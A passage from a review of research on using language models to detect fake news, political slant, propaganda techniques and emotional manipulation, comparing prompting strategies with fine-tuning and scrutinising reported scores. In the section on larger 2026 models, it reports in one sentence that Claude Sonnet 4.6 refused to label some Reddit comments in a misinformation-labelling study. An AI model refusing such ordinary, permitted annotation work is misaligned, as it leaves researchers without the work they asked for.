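| Fake news, Portuguese | 5,760 | 0.333 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
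| Political leaning, Qbias | 17,403 | 0.333 | 0.441 | 0.787 |
| Fake news, English | 18,556 | 0.629 | 0.623 | 0.869 |
| Political leaning, CheckThat | 45,066 | 0.333 | 0.476 | 0.802 |

Maggini and colleagues report that fine-tuning beat prompting in 28 of 33 comparisons. Their tables contain only 30 pairs of model and dataset, and fine-tuning won 25 of them. Both counts leave five losses. Prompting worked better for Llama on the headlines, for Mistral on the articles, and for Qwen on the articles, the English tweets and the Spanish news. If the Spanish labels were swapped, prompting would also have worked better for Llama and Mistral on the Spanish news, and fine-tuning would have won 23 of 30.

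Prompting beat fine-tuning on only four datasets, all among the five with the smallest training sets. A team with 645 labelled articles might reasonably try prompts first, but with 17,000 labelled items, fine-tuning was ahead by more than 0.2 every time. The comparison also gave prompting an advantage, because each model was tested with up to 19 prompts and only the one that scored best on the test set was counted.

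Some of the winning scores mean little. On the Bulgarian tweets, a program that calls every tweet harmless would score 0.955, higher than any of the three models scored with any prompt or after fine-tuning. No prompt beat the baseline on English fake news either.

Fine-tuning doesn't require a large model. RoBERTa-large, an older model with 354 million weights that outputs a label instead of continuing a text, scored 0.865 on the hyperpartisan articles, 0.850 on the headlines and 0.923 on the English tweets. Each score is higher than any from the three larger models, prompted or fine-tuned.

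### Codebook and examples in one prompt

Maggini and colleagues added examples only to the general prompt, never to a codebook, although a person learning to label texts would normally get both. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* on three other political tasks: sorting sentences from party manifestos by policy, news reports by type of protest, and reports from Pakistan by type of political violence. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are also outdated.

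For each text to be judged, the program chose the most similar labelled texts in the training set as examples, rather than choosing them at random or for diversity. It used 8 examples for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for violence. The scores are weighted F1 on the test sets.

| Model and task | Label names only | Codebook | Nearest examples | Codebook and nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
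| Mistral 7B, manifestos | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.555 | 0.551 |
| Mistral 7B, protests | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| Mistral 7B, violence | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.778 | 0.774 |
| Llama 70B, manifestos | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.610 | 0.570 |
| Llama 70B, protests | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.639 |
| Llama 70B, violence | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.805 | 0.806 |

The codebook helped considerably on violence when the prompt had no examples. Once the prompt had similar examples, adding the codebook barely helped and sometimes lowered the score. The codebook prompt showed only 30 of the 49 categories for manifestos, which could explain part of the loss there, so Mishra and colleagues also compared prompts with identical lists of labels. In that comparison, the codebook changed the score by between −0.051 and +0.022.

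This doesn't rule out a benefit from combining a codebook with a few random examples, which carry much less information about the text in question. When Mishra and colleagues added random examples to the codebook, the results were mixed, as they were in the ten datasets. Mistral's score rose from 0.548 to 0.635 on violence but fell from 0.658 to 0.615 on protests.

### Why similar examples work

Examples chosen for their similarity to the text being classified beat the same number of random ones in all twelve of Mishra and colleagues' comparisons, usually by a wide margin. On manifestos, the three most similar examples raised Mistral's score from 0.404 to 0.549, and going up to 20 added nothing. Choosing similar examples also worked better than covering every category. A manifesto prompt with the eight most similar examples scored 0.551, compared with 0.513 for one with 98 examples, two from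 each of the 49 categories.

A diverse set, by contrast, takes no account of the text to be judged. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a compromise that picks examples one at a time by a weighted score:

α × similarity to the text + (1 − α) × difference from the examples already chosen

With α = 1, the program picks the nearest texts even if they resemble each other. Lower values make it avoid examples that resemble those it has already picked.

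Much of the gain from similar examples can be achieved without a language model. Mishra and colleagues also gave each text the most common label among its nearest examples. On the test sets, this method alone achieved 75% of Mistral's improvement over the codebook on manifestos and 93% on violence. The language models added most when the nearest examples had different labels.

The method also needs a large stock of labelled texts, between 4,710 and 20,978 here, so it loses the main advantage of few-shot prompting, which is needing few labels. Neighbours can also be similar just because they come from the same source. When the researchers excluded examples from the same manifesto as the sentence to be judged, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483. A news detector could similarly gain from examples by the same outlet.

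### When the definition changes

Accuracy can't show whether a model follows a codebook, because the label name, definition and examples normally all lead to the same answer. To tell their effects apart, Mishra and colleagues moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". Without examples, Mistral followed the new definitions on 11% of protest reports and kept to the original labels on 56%. Fine-tuning on the original labels made models keep to them more often in all six combinations of model and task, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but made them follow definitions more often in only one combination.

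Examples changed the answers much more. When the researchers moved every definition but kept the examples' old labels, Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the task, when they relabelled the examples to match the definitions.

Swapping familiar names is a harsher test than narrowing what counts as "manipulative", so a model might follow an ordinary codebook revision more readily. Still, a team that revises its codebook should relabel its examples too. If it uses a fine-tuned detector, it will probably have to relabel the training data and retrain the model, and the fine-tuning scores don't reflect that extra work.

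### Larger models in 2026

Maggini and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't run larger models or pay for commercial ones. More recent experiments have used such models, but on other datasets, so these experiments test the general conclusions without repeating the comparison.

Fine-tuning still outperformed zero-shot prompting in Lee, Tian and colleagues' *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026). They collected 900 Reddit comments on three false claims and labelled each as believing the claim, correcting it or doing neither. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62. The best zero-shot model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.42, partly because it refused to label some comments. The prompts contained no examples, and adding some might have raised these scores. Changing only the prompt's wording sometimes made a large difference. In one case, on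 the environmental claim, replacing general label names with specific ones raised macro-F1 from 0.31 to 0.54.

On the vaccine messages, by contrast, GPT-5.1 with eight examples statistically matched the best trained classifier that dos Santos and colleagues tested. Newer models also seem to handle political slant better than the small models, which did badly on it. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), scores from three commercial models using a single prompt accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in human partisanship scores for 250 news segments. That task uses a scale instead of three labels, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the small models' results.

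Adding examples makes less difference with strong models. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), which uses Chinese policy texts, found only modest gains from examples for frontier models and a large gain from fine-tuning. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested zero to five examples on Reddit posts with cancer misinformation. GPT-5.5's weighted F1 rose from 0.885 with no examples to 0.896 with two, its best score. Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 0.888 to 0.893, and the much older GPT-4o from 0.888 to 0.891.

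Models with such similar scores can still flag largely different posts. The researchers ran GPT-4o with one example and Gemini with five on their whole collection of posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini 3,680, but they agreed on only 1,730, about 35% of the posts that at least one of them flagged.

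## Propaganda techniques in news: one-shot prompts and automatically revised definitions

On the ten news and tweet datasets, each model gave a single verdict per text. Many propaganda researchers also want models to name every persuasion technique in a text, and sometimes to identify the exact words that use it. Published F1 scores for versions of GPT-4 on such tasks mostly fall between 0.13 and 0.58. Most of that range comes from differences in the task, some from scoring, and little from the choice of prompt.

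### From six techniques to 25

Most of the experiments use the Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC), a 2019 collection of about 370 news articles, nearly all propagandistic. Its annotators marked phrases that use any of 18 techniques, and the organisers of a 2020 competition used a shorter list of 14. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later competitions extended the list to 23 techniques, and that its own competition then extended it to 25. The texts in that competition are mostly parliamentary debates, in five Slavic languages.

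In the invented sentence "The minister's cronies have butchered the hospital budget", "butchered" is an example of loaded language, which means using words with strong emotional implications. "Cronies" is an example of name-calling, which means giving a person or group a label that the audience fears or hates. But "cronies" is also an emotional word, so a model that uses only these definitions could reasonably classify it as both. The guidelines for the Slavic competition separate the two techniques by reserving name-calling for words that characterise someone.

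A detector's score depends on the unit of the answer as much as on the definitions. Suppose the correct labels are loaded language for "butchered" and name-calling for "cronies", but a detector marks all of "cronies have butchered the hospital budget" as loaded language and finds nothing else. If it only has to list the techniques in the article, it gets loaded language right and misses name-calling. If it has to mark where loaded language occurs, only one of the six words it marked is correct. With partial credit, precision for that phrase is 1/6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.29, while exact matching gives an F1 of zero.

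People also find it hard to label propaganda techniques. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) cite agreement scores for the PTC annotators, where 1 is perfect. When both phrase and technique had to match, agreement was 0.24 to 0.28 at first. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after the annotators went through their labels with a third person.

### Whole articles, and an attempt to repeat the result

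Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina (2023), in *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection*, used the easier version of the task, in which the model read a whole article and listed which of the 14 techniques occurred anywhere in it. They tested GPT-4 and three versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on the corpus, all long outdated. One prompt asked only for labels, and a chain-of-thought prompt also asked for reasoning. Both defined each technique and gave a short example of it, so they were few-shot prompts with 14 examples. The experiment has no zero-shot score for comparison.

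| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, labels only | 0.529 | 0.645 | 0.581 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.569 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned, labels only | 0.444 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned, chain of thought | 0.486 | 0.282 | 0.357 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned, no instructions | 0.475 | 0.325 | 0.386 |

These scores are micro-averaged, so they pool all the labels and common techniques count most. Sprenkamp and colleagues call GPT-4's result comparable to that of the best of the trained models, a RoBERTa system with an F1 of 0.634. However, they took the RoBERTa score from a different test set, whose labels aren't public.

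Scoring whole articles also makes high scores easier to get. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4's F1 for loaded language was 0.936. GPT-4 probably put this label on all 75 test articles, since a program that did so would get the same score if 66 of them contained loaded language (2 × 66 / (75 + 66) = 0.936).

When Szwoch, Staszkow and colleagues (2024) reran the chain-of-thought prompt in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Propaganda Detection Task*, F1 fell from 0.573 to 0.540, and they concluded that the earlier results could not be replicated. The drop is small, but GPT-4 gave many more labels the second time. If the test set had 358 correct labels, which fits the precision and recall figures, it gave 364 labels in the first run, 207 of them right, and 497 in the second, 231 of them right. The temperature was 0 both times, which should have kept the answers nearly the same.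 OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

Chain-of-thought prompting also scored zero on five techniques in the original experiment. The label names suggest a simpler explanation than that of Sprenkamp and colleagues, who took the zeros as a sign that GPT-4 couldn't reason about these techniques.

| Label | GPT-4, labels only | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4 Turbo, labels only | GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought |
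|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal_to_fear-prejudice | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Black-and-White_Fallacy | 0.55 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Flag-Waving | 0.32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Thought-terminating_Cliches | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These four are the only labels of the 14 that contain a hyphen. They scored zero in all seven chain-of-thought runs in the two papers, which used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 Turbo. The fifth technique, bandwagon, also scored zero with GPT-4's other prompt. Most likely the scoring program used a hyphen to separate the label from the explanation and split these four names. Only the original outputs could confirm this. If so, the chain-of-thought prompt got no credit for correct answers on four techniques and still scored within a point of the other prompt, so it may have been the better prompt.

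One other version of GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.09 in the repeat. Its figures are consistent with 24 counted labels across 75 articles, 17 of them correct. Szwoch and colleagues list answers with invented technique names or with descriptions instead of labels, so this also looks like a parsing failure.

### Five prompts for six techniques

In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2024) set a much harder task. Their models had to copy out every phrase that used a given technique. They chose six common techniques and wrote a separate prompt for each, always with its definition. They compared five kinds of prompt:

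| Prompt | What the model does | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Applies the definition and lists the phrases | 0 |
| One-shot | Does the same after seeing an example article with its phrases and an explanation | 1 |
| Chain of thought | Reasons about each phrase, says yes or no, then lists the phrases | 0 |
| Generated knowledge | Writes down what the technique is and why certain phrases fit it, then lists them | 1 |
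| Self-consistency | Explains before answering, does so several times, and the majority answer counts | 1 |

The next table gives F1 for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the three models. The last two columns give scores for models trained on the corpus: a multi-granularity network (MGN) from 2019, which combines judgments about sentences and phrases, and a RoBERTa system that did well in the 2020 competition.

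| Technique | Zero-shot | One-shot | Chain of thought | Generated knowledge | Self-consistency | MGN | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Loaded language | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Doubt | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
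| Flag-waving | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.08 and 0.14, and Claude 3 Opus between 0.12 and 0.14. For all three models, every prompt with an example matched or beat the zero-shot prompt's average, but never by more than 0.03. Scores for individual techniques could still fall. With one example, GPT-3.5's F1 for name-calling dropped from 0.21 to 0.13.

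For loaded language, the example helped GPT-4 Turbo mainly by making it flag fewer phrases. Recall stayed at about 0.39 while precision rose from 0.11 to 0.17, so the model went from flagging roughly 3.5 phrases for every annotated phrase to flagging 2.2. Five out of six flags were still wrong according to the corpus's labels. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of those flags may have been real cases the annotators missed, which is plausible given how little the annotators agreed at first.

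The small differences between prompts deserve little weight. Jose and Greenstadt tried several wordings of most prompts and reported the one with the highest average. They tried six wordings of the zero-shot prompt, three each of one-shot and chain of thought, two of self-consistency and one of generated knowledge. This favours the zero-shot prompt, which had the most chances of a lucky score. They also used the same articles to choose the wordings and to test them.

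### How much the task explains

The prompting score of 0.16 and the RoBERTa team's 0.67 almost certainly come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that prompting did much worse. The 2020 competition had one part in which programs searched for propagandistic phrases and another in which they received the phrases and only named the technique. According to Szwoch and colleagues, the same RoBERTa team scored 0.49 at finding phrases. It could hardly have scored 0.67 at finding and naming them together, so the 0.67 must come from the naming part.

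MGN is the fairer comparison because it had to do both. With a one-shot prompt and no training on the corpus, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.15, about the same as MGN's 0.14.

Szwoch and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as Jose and Greenstadt, so readers can compare the model's scores across four tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| List the techniques in a whole article | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.63 (other test set) |
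| Find propagandistic phrases without naming the technique | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Name the technique of a given phrase | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Find the phrases and match them to a technique | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.14 |

The last row averages six techniques with equal weight, whereas the others cover 14, so only large differences are meaningful. Moving from articles to phrases cut the model's score by about two-thirds, far more than any change of prompt did. *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* (Hasanain and colleagues, 2024) reports the same decline as the task moved from a yes-or-no question about a paragraph to naming techniques and then to marking phrases. Trained models are just as sensitive to the unit of text. When Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt changed their own detector's task from phrases to whole sentences, its F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82.

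The task doesn't fully explain the low scores, since the trained models in the second and third rows scored far higher on the same task. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.23 when naming phrases, even with a definition and an example of each technique. GPT-3.5 scored 0.30, but only because it was moderately good at detecting loaded language, and its F1 on every other technique was below 0.07.

Szwoch and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo mark propaganda in Polish news. A human annotator accepted 74 of 100 marked fragments as propaganda, but the model had named the wrong technique in 23 of those 74. Some errors came from the names of the techniques. For example, it labelled "I appeal to the government" as an appeal to authority, and a post with emojis of the Polish and Belarusian flags as flag-waving.

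### Why one example cannot show 25 labels

A one-shot prompt that covered all 25 techniques would show a single text with its labels. Even if that text used three techniques, the prompt would give only names or definitions for the other 22. The example might also bias the model toward assigning three labels per text, which would be a problem when most paragraphs have none.

One example per technique is better, but it still doesn't show how to tell that technique from similar ones. A model needs both examples, or a rule, to learn that "cronies" belongs under name-calling and "butchered" under loaded language. With 25 techniques, it could confuse 300 pairs (25 × 24 / 2). Most pairs are easy to tell apart, but some, such as whataboutism and appeal to hypocrisy, are not.

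Prompt length is another obstacle. Sprenkamp and colleagues fitted 14 definitions and examples into about 740 tokens by using a single short passage for each technique. Passages this short lose the context that makes them propaganda. Their example of the doubt technique, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?", could be an ordinary question from a local reporter. Whole articles keep the context, but 25 of them would make a very long prompt.

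A third option is to ask 25 separate yes-or-no questions, each with its own definition and example. The labels then no longer have to share space in one prompt, but false alarms add up. If each question produced a wrong "yes" 10% of the time, a harmless paragraph would get 2.5 wrong labels on average. If the errors were independent, only about 7% of harmless paragraphs would get no wrong labels (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07).

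Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, with chain-of-thought prompts and no training. According to Piskorski and colleagues, Jose and Greenstadt split the techniques into two groups, each with its own prompt, to avoid overloading the model with 25 definitions at once. Their system had the best macro-F1 in four of the competition's five languages, with scores from 0.21 in Russian to 0.32 in Bulgarian and Polish. The competition results don't show how much the split contributed, since the other teams used different models and most trained them.

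### Definitions rewritten from labelled errors

In *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent*, Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025) describe their entry to the same competition, in which a model answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each paragraph. They call their prompts one-shot, but the template in their appendix contains only a definition and an output format. With the organisers' definitions, GPT-4.1 mini had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.15, so about 85% of its "yes" answers were wrong.

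They then had GPT-4.1 mini revise the definitions. Automatic prompt optimisation of this kind uses labelled texts to change the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. It went as follows:

1. For each technique, the model read training paragraphs along with the correct label and the phrases that annotators had marked.
2. It explained the label. If the label didn't follow from the definition, the model had to accept the label and propose a better definition.
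3. The model merged the proposals for each technique into its definition one at a time, and each merged version became the starting point for the next.
4. The researchers put the 25 final definitions into the original prompts and tested them on paragraphs they had held back.

The model produced 1,038 proposals, half of them for repetition, slogans and name-calling. The average definition grew from 564 to 1,733 characters. This growth was almost inevitable because the merging instructions told the model to add anything new and not to remove anything important. The procedure never tested whether a proposal improved the answers before merging it. An error in the training labels could also end up in a definition.

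The original definition of "casting doubt" covers attacks on someone's credibility that take the place of a proper argument. The revised version also covers asking for missing information and expressing scepticism about whether a process works. This is a problem because an opposition politician who asks what a bill will cost could now count as using a propaganda technique.

The new definitions raised F1 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1 8B but lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B. For most techniques, recall rose and precision fell, as expected with broader definitions. Sawiński and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the new definitions improved precision. A detector with a precision of 0.15 needed narrower definitions. A person revising them by hand, as a team did for Lithuanian comments, could have aimed directly for narrower ones.

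Fine-tuning did make the model more selective. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on correct labels with explanations, using more negative than positive cases. Precision rose to 0.38 and recall fell to 0.26, for a net increase in F1 from about 0.25 to 0.31. Their best results came from combining this model with the new definitions, which restored some of the lost recall.

How well the method did in each language is unclear. In the official competition results, the team's macro-F1 was 0.29 in Polish but between 0.02 and 0.05 in the other four languages. Sawiński and colleagues report that their best model ranked between first and third in every language, but they submitted some of those answers after the deadline. Neither set of results compares the original and revised definitions on the competition texts.

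### Optimising the reasoning in the examples

A newer method leaves the definitions alone and improves the examples. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, start from articles with marked phrases and search for written reasoning that leads a model to those phrases. Their method, ReCoT, works like this:

1. For each training article, a model (Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion weights) writes out its reasoning and then marks phrases, without any examples.
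2. A program scores the marked phrases against the annotators' phrases, with partial credit for overlap.
3. The model tries the article again, this time with the reasoning for one to three other training articles in the prompt as examples.
4. If the new score is higher, the new reasoning replaces the old, and the program becomes slightly more likely to pick it as an example for other articles.
5. After 25 rounds, the program draws one to five pieces of reasoning from the final pool and uses them as examples for new articles.

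The search uses the labels only to compute the score, so nobody has to write explanations by hand. Afroz and colleagues tested the method on the PTC and on 1,266 articles about two Indian political controversies, in which they had marked 3,922 phrases as examples of 20 techniques. The table shows Mistral Small's average F1, with partial credit.

| Method | Indian news | PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.263 | 0.187 |
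| One-shot | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| Two-shot | 0.154 | 0.195 |
| Reprompting | 0.326 | 0.160 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.213 | 0.171 |
| GEPA | 0.296 | 0.233 |
| ReCoT, three examples | 0.364 | 0.155 |
| ReCoT, three examples, equal chances for all reasoning | 0.367 | 0.168 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.412 | 0.235 |

Other automatic optimisers include Reprompting, which also searches for better examples of worked reasoning; EvoPrompt, which mutates and recombines prompts; and GEPA, which rewrites prompts after the model analyses earlier results.

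The two-shot score on Indian news is probably an error, since precision, recall and F1 are all exactly 0.154. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.254 with one example to 0.275 with two, without a similar collapse.

ReCoT clearly helped on the Indian articles but did worse than a zero-shot prompt with the same model on the PTC, where GEPA came within 0.002 of fine-tuning. Preferring improved reasoning in step 4 seems to add nothing, because giving every piece of reasoning an equal chance worked slightly better on both datasets.

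As evidence that the search works, Afroz and colleagues cite the rise in scores on the training articles over the 25 rounds and the fall in the number of replacements towards zero. Both would happen even if the shared examples were useless, because the model ran at a temperature of 1, so its answers varied by chance, and the program kept the best one for each article. With independent attempts of equal quality, the chance that attempt number t beats all the earlier ones is 1/t, which is 50% for the second attempt and 4% for the twenty-fifth.

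Experts also rated 20 pieces of reasoning. The share that kept to the right technique and explained it well rose from 0% before the search to 83% after it. The raters didn't know which version they were reading, so the explanations probably did improve, but detection on the PTC did not.

The researchers attribute the weak PTC results to the many unrelated events its articles cover, which mean that the examples in the prompt are often about a different topic from the article. Their own transfer test makes this doubtful, because examples about Indian protests gave better results on the PTC, though they are unlikely to have matched its topics better. Average F1 was between 0.185 and 0.224 with reasoning taken from the Indian articles, compared with 0.155 to 0.172 with reasoning from the PTC itself.

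## Emotional manipulation in Lithuanian comments: four versions of a zero-shot prompt

In the Slavic competition, GPT-4.1 mini revised its own definitions, and many of them became broader. People who revise a prompt by hand can instead target a particular kind of error. In *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques*, Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of a prompt for finding emotional manipulation in Lithuanian comments. The last version had the best average score, but they changed too many things at once to show which change helped. It also scored lower on every other model they tried.

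The dataset has 1,000 reader comments, 895 from an archive of Lithuanian news portals and 105 from Facebook discussions. Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues explain in *A dataset for detecting emotional manipulation techniques in Lithuanian text* (2026) that they found the archive comments through keyword searches for likely targets of hate speech, then kept the ones that looked manipulative. The scores therefore don't show how often a prompt would wrongly flag ordinary comments.

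Four researchers marked every phrase that used one of 14 techniques, 5,300 phrases in all. Phrases could overlap, and the same words could have several labels. Before the researchers discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.64 for flag-waving (appeals to patriotism) but only 0.23 for reductio ad Hitlerum (discrediting someone by comparison with Hitler or the Nazis). The four then settled the final labels together.

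### From a bare question to written conditions

The team developed the prompts on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced.

| Version | Number of prompts | What the prompt gave the model | What the model had to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1 | The task and the answer format | Yes or no, technique, phrase, emotion |
| Lists | 1 | The names of 14 techniques and 21 emotions | Yes or no, technique, phrase, emotion |
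| Definitions | 14, one per technique | The technique's definition and a list of emotions | Yes or no, phrase, emotion |
| Conditions | 14, one per technique | The definition, conditions that a phrase must meet, and an instruction to check them | The phrase, or "not found" |

The bare prompt asked whether a comment was "emotionally manipulative (aiming to evoke emotions in the reader)", a definition broad enough to cover a message of condolence.

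The conditions prompt for the doubt technique is much narrower. A phrase must state or imply that something is wrong, unreliable, unclear or questionable, and must aim to make others doubt a person, institution, position or action. "I'm not sure the match starts at seven" would meet only the first condition. If a phrase fails either condition, the model has to answer "not found" and say which one it failed.

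All four versions are zero-shot, although the conditions prompt for doubt is close to few-shot because it includes five short phrases such as "Something is wrong here". Each phrase illustrates only one of the two conditions, so none is a complete example of the technique, but they probably give the model some of the help that examples would.

### Fewer labels, then far more phrases

The bare prompt produced so many names for the same technique, such as "Sowing Doubt and Distrust" and "Encouraging Doubt and Distrust", that the researchers couldn't score it by technique. Adding the lists cut the number of different labels by 97%, but the model still sometimes gave an emotion from the second list as a technique. The researchers standardised most of the stray labels by hand and left out phrases whose labels they couldn't match to a technique. Those phrases couldn't count as false alarms, so the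 precision of the lists prompt may be slightly too high.

The next table compares the other versions at temperature 0. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and the number of marked phrases for each technique. A phrase counts as correct if it has the right technique and either lies inside the annotators' phrase or covers at least half of it. Precision and recall pool all the phrases, while mean F1 gives each technique equal weight.

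| Version | Phrases the model marked | Correct | Annotators' phrases missed | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,800 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Definitions | about 13,800 | 4,200 | 1,100 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Conditions | about 8,800 | 3,800 | 1,500 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

With the definitions prompts, the model marked nearly 14 phrases per comment, although the average comment is 238 characters long. Recall rose sharply, but the false alarms from 14 separate prompts added up to about 9,700 wrong phrases that an annotator would have had to delete.

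The conditions roughly halved the number of false alarms and lost fewer than 400 correct phrases. The effect varied by technique. For doubt, correct phrases rose from about 430 to 460 while false alarms fell from 840 to 460. The conditions for appeals to fear seem to have been too strict, since false alarms fell from about 350 to 66 but correct phrases, out of a possible 195, also fell from 155 to 65. Detection of name-calling got worse, with false alarms rising from about 810 to 1,110.

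### Hitler comparisons and slogans

Reductio ad Hitlerum was the clearest success. The lists prompt found 15 of the 55 phrases. The definitions prompt found 44 but also wrongly marked 55 others. The conditions prompt found 47 and wrongly marked only 10, for an F1 of 0.77 when scored by character and 0.84 when scored by phrase.

The model did best on the technique that people had agreed on least, possibly because annotators working alone overlooked some of these rare phrases and added them after discussion. A comparison with Hitler is usually easy to recognise once someone points it out. The result depends on only 55 phrases in 40 comments, so it could differ considerably on a new sample.

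Slogans were a failure, with a character-based F1 of 0.19. The annotators had marked 45.

| Version | Slogans the model marked | Correct, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 62 | 24 |
| Definitions | about 1,240 | 38 |
| Conditions | about 290 | 39 |

The plain list of names, with an F1 of about 0.35, did better here than the definition or the conditions. The definition may have led the model to treat almost any short, punchy sentence as a slogan.

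The annotators also used knowledge that the comments don't contain. They counted "Let's vote for Him, and there won't be a war" as a slogan because it recurred in a social media campaign. A model given one comment at a time can't identify a recurring phrase unless its training data covered the campaign. A list of current slogans in the prompt might solve this, but better conditions won't.

### When a correct phrase still needs editing

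The team wanted the model to mark phrases for annotators to check. They considered a prompt useful if it found at least half of the relevant phrases and more than half of the phrases it returned needed no correction. They measured this with a stricter version of F1 that counts only exact matches. Only reductio ad Hitlerum scored above 0.5, at 0.57.

Taken literally, even that prompt fails the second requirement. Of the 57 phrases it returned, 26 matched the annotators' phrases exactly, or 46%.

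Some of the inexact matches may come from a conflict between the prompts and the annotation rules. The conditions prompt for doubt required the model to end each phrase without punctuation, but the annotators included question marks and exclamation marks because they add emotional force. A model that followed this instruction could never exactly match a rhetorical question, which is one of the most common ways to express doubt. Ignoring final punctuation when comparing phrases would fix this without running the model again.

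### Stability across runs

Butkienė and colleagues also measured how much the answers changed when they ran the same prompt several times. For phrases, their measure is:

variation = 1 − (different phrases in one run / different phrases across all runs)

Suppose each of five runs marks 3,000 phrases, and together they mark 4,000 different phrases. The variation is 1 − 3,000/4,000 = 0.25, so each run misses a quarter of the phrases marked in at least one run. For five runs of equal size, the variation is 0 if they mark the same phrases and 0.8 if they have no phrase in common.

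The variation was between 0.21 and 0.38 at temperature 0, and between 0.48 and 0.63 at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, an annotator who ran a prompt twice would see a noticeably different set of phrases. Some of these differences are probably trivial, because a phrase with one extra word counts as a new phrase.

Verdicts on whole comments looked far more stable, with a variation of at most 0.025 at temperature 0 and 0.054 at temperature 1, but they had little room to change because nearly all of them were "manipulative". Even the bare prompt, which produced the fewest such verdicts, produced them for 88.6% of the comments at temperature 0.

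Precision and recall were only slightly lower at temperature 1, so the extra randomness must have mostly replaced some phrases with others about as likely to be right. A stable F1 score therefore doesn't mean that the model marks the same phrases each time. The team didn't test whether keeping only the phrases that appear in most runs would remove false alarms.

Another of the paper's measures is hard to interpret. The model sometimes returned a summary or an explanation instead of words from the comment. The paper reports that the number of these unusable answers varied by 75% to 86% at temperature 1. It divides each run's count by a "cumulative number across all runs". If that number is the sum of the five counts, the measure averages 80% however stable the model is.

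The main paper says that refining the prompt made the output more stable. The evidence for this is good for the move from the bare prompt to lists, at least for labels, but much weaker for the conditions prompts, which the team ran only at temperature 0. The main paper says in one place that the conditions prompts were not run five times like the others, but it also reports that they reduced variation between runs. The companion paper says that every prompt was run five times. The main paper lists as a limitation that the team did not verify the stability of the conditions prompts.

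### Too many changes at once

Butkienė and colleagues say that their prompt versions differ in several ways at once, so improvements can't be attributed to any single change. To turn the definitions prompt into the conditions prompt, they added the conditions and the self-check, removed the list of emotions, stopped asking for an emotion and simplified the answer format.

Removing the emotions could have helped by itself. The annotators had tried labelling emotions too, but gave up because they disagreed so much. A sentence calling migrants thieves and terrorists, for instance, could evoke fear, distrust or anger. A model that has to name an emotion for every phrase may start flagging emotional phrases in general, which would produce false alarms like those from the definitions prompts. Rerunning those prompts without the emotions would test this, and would take 14,000 requests (14 prompts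 for each of 1,000 comments).

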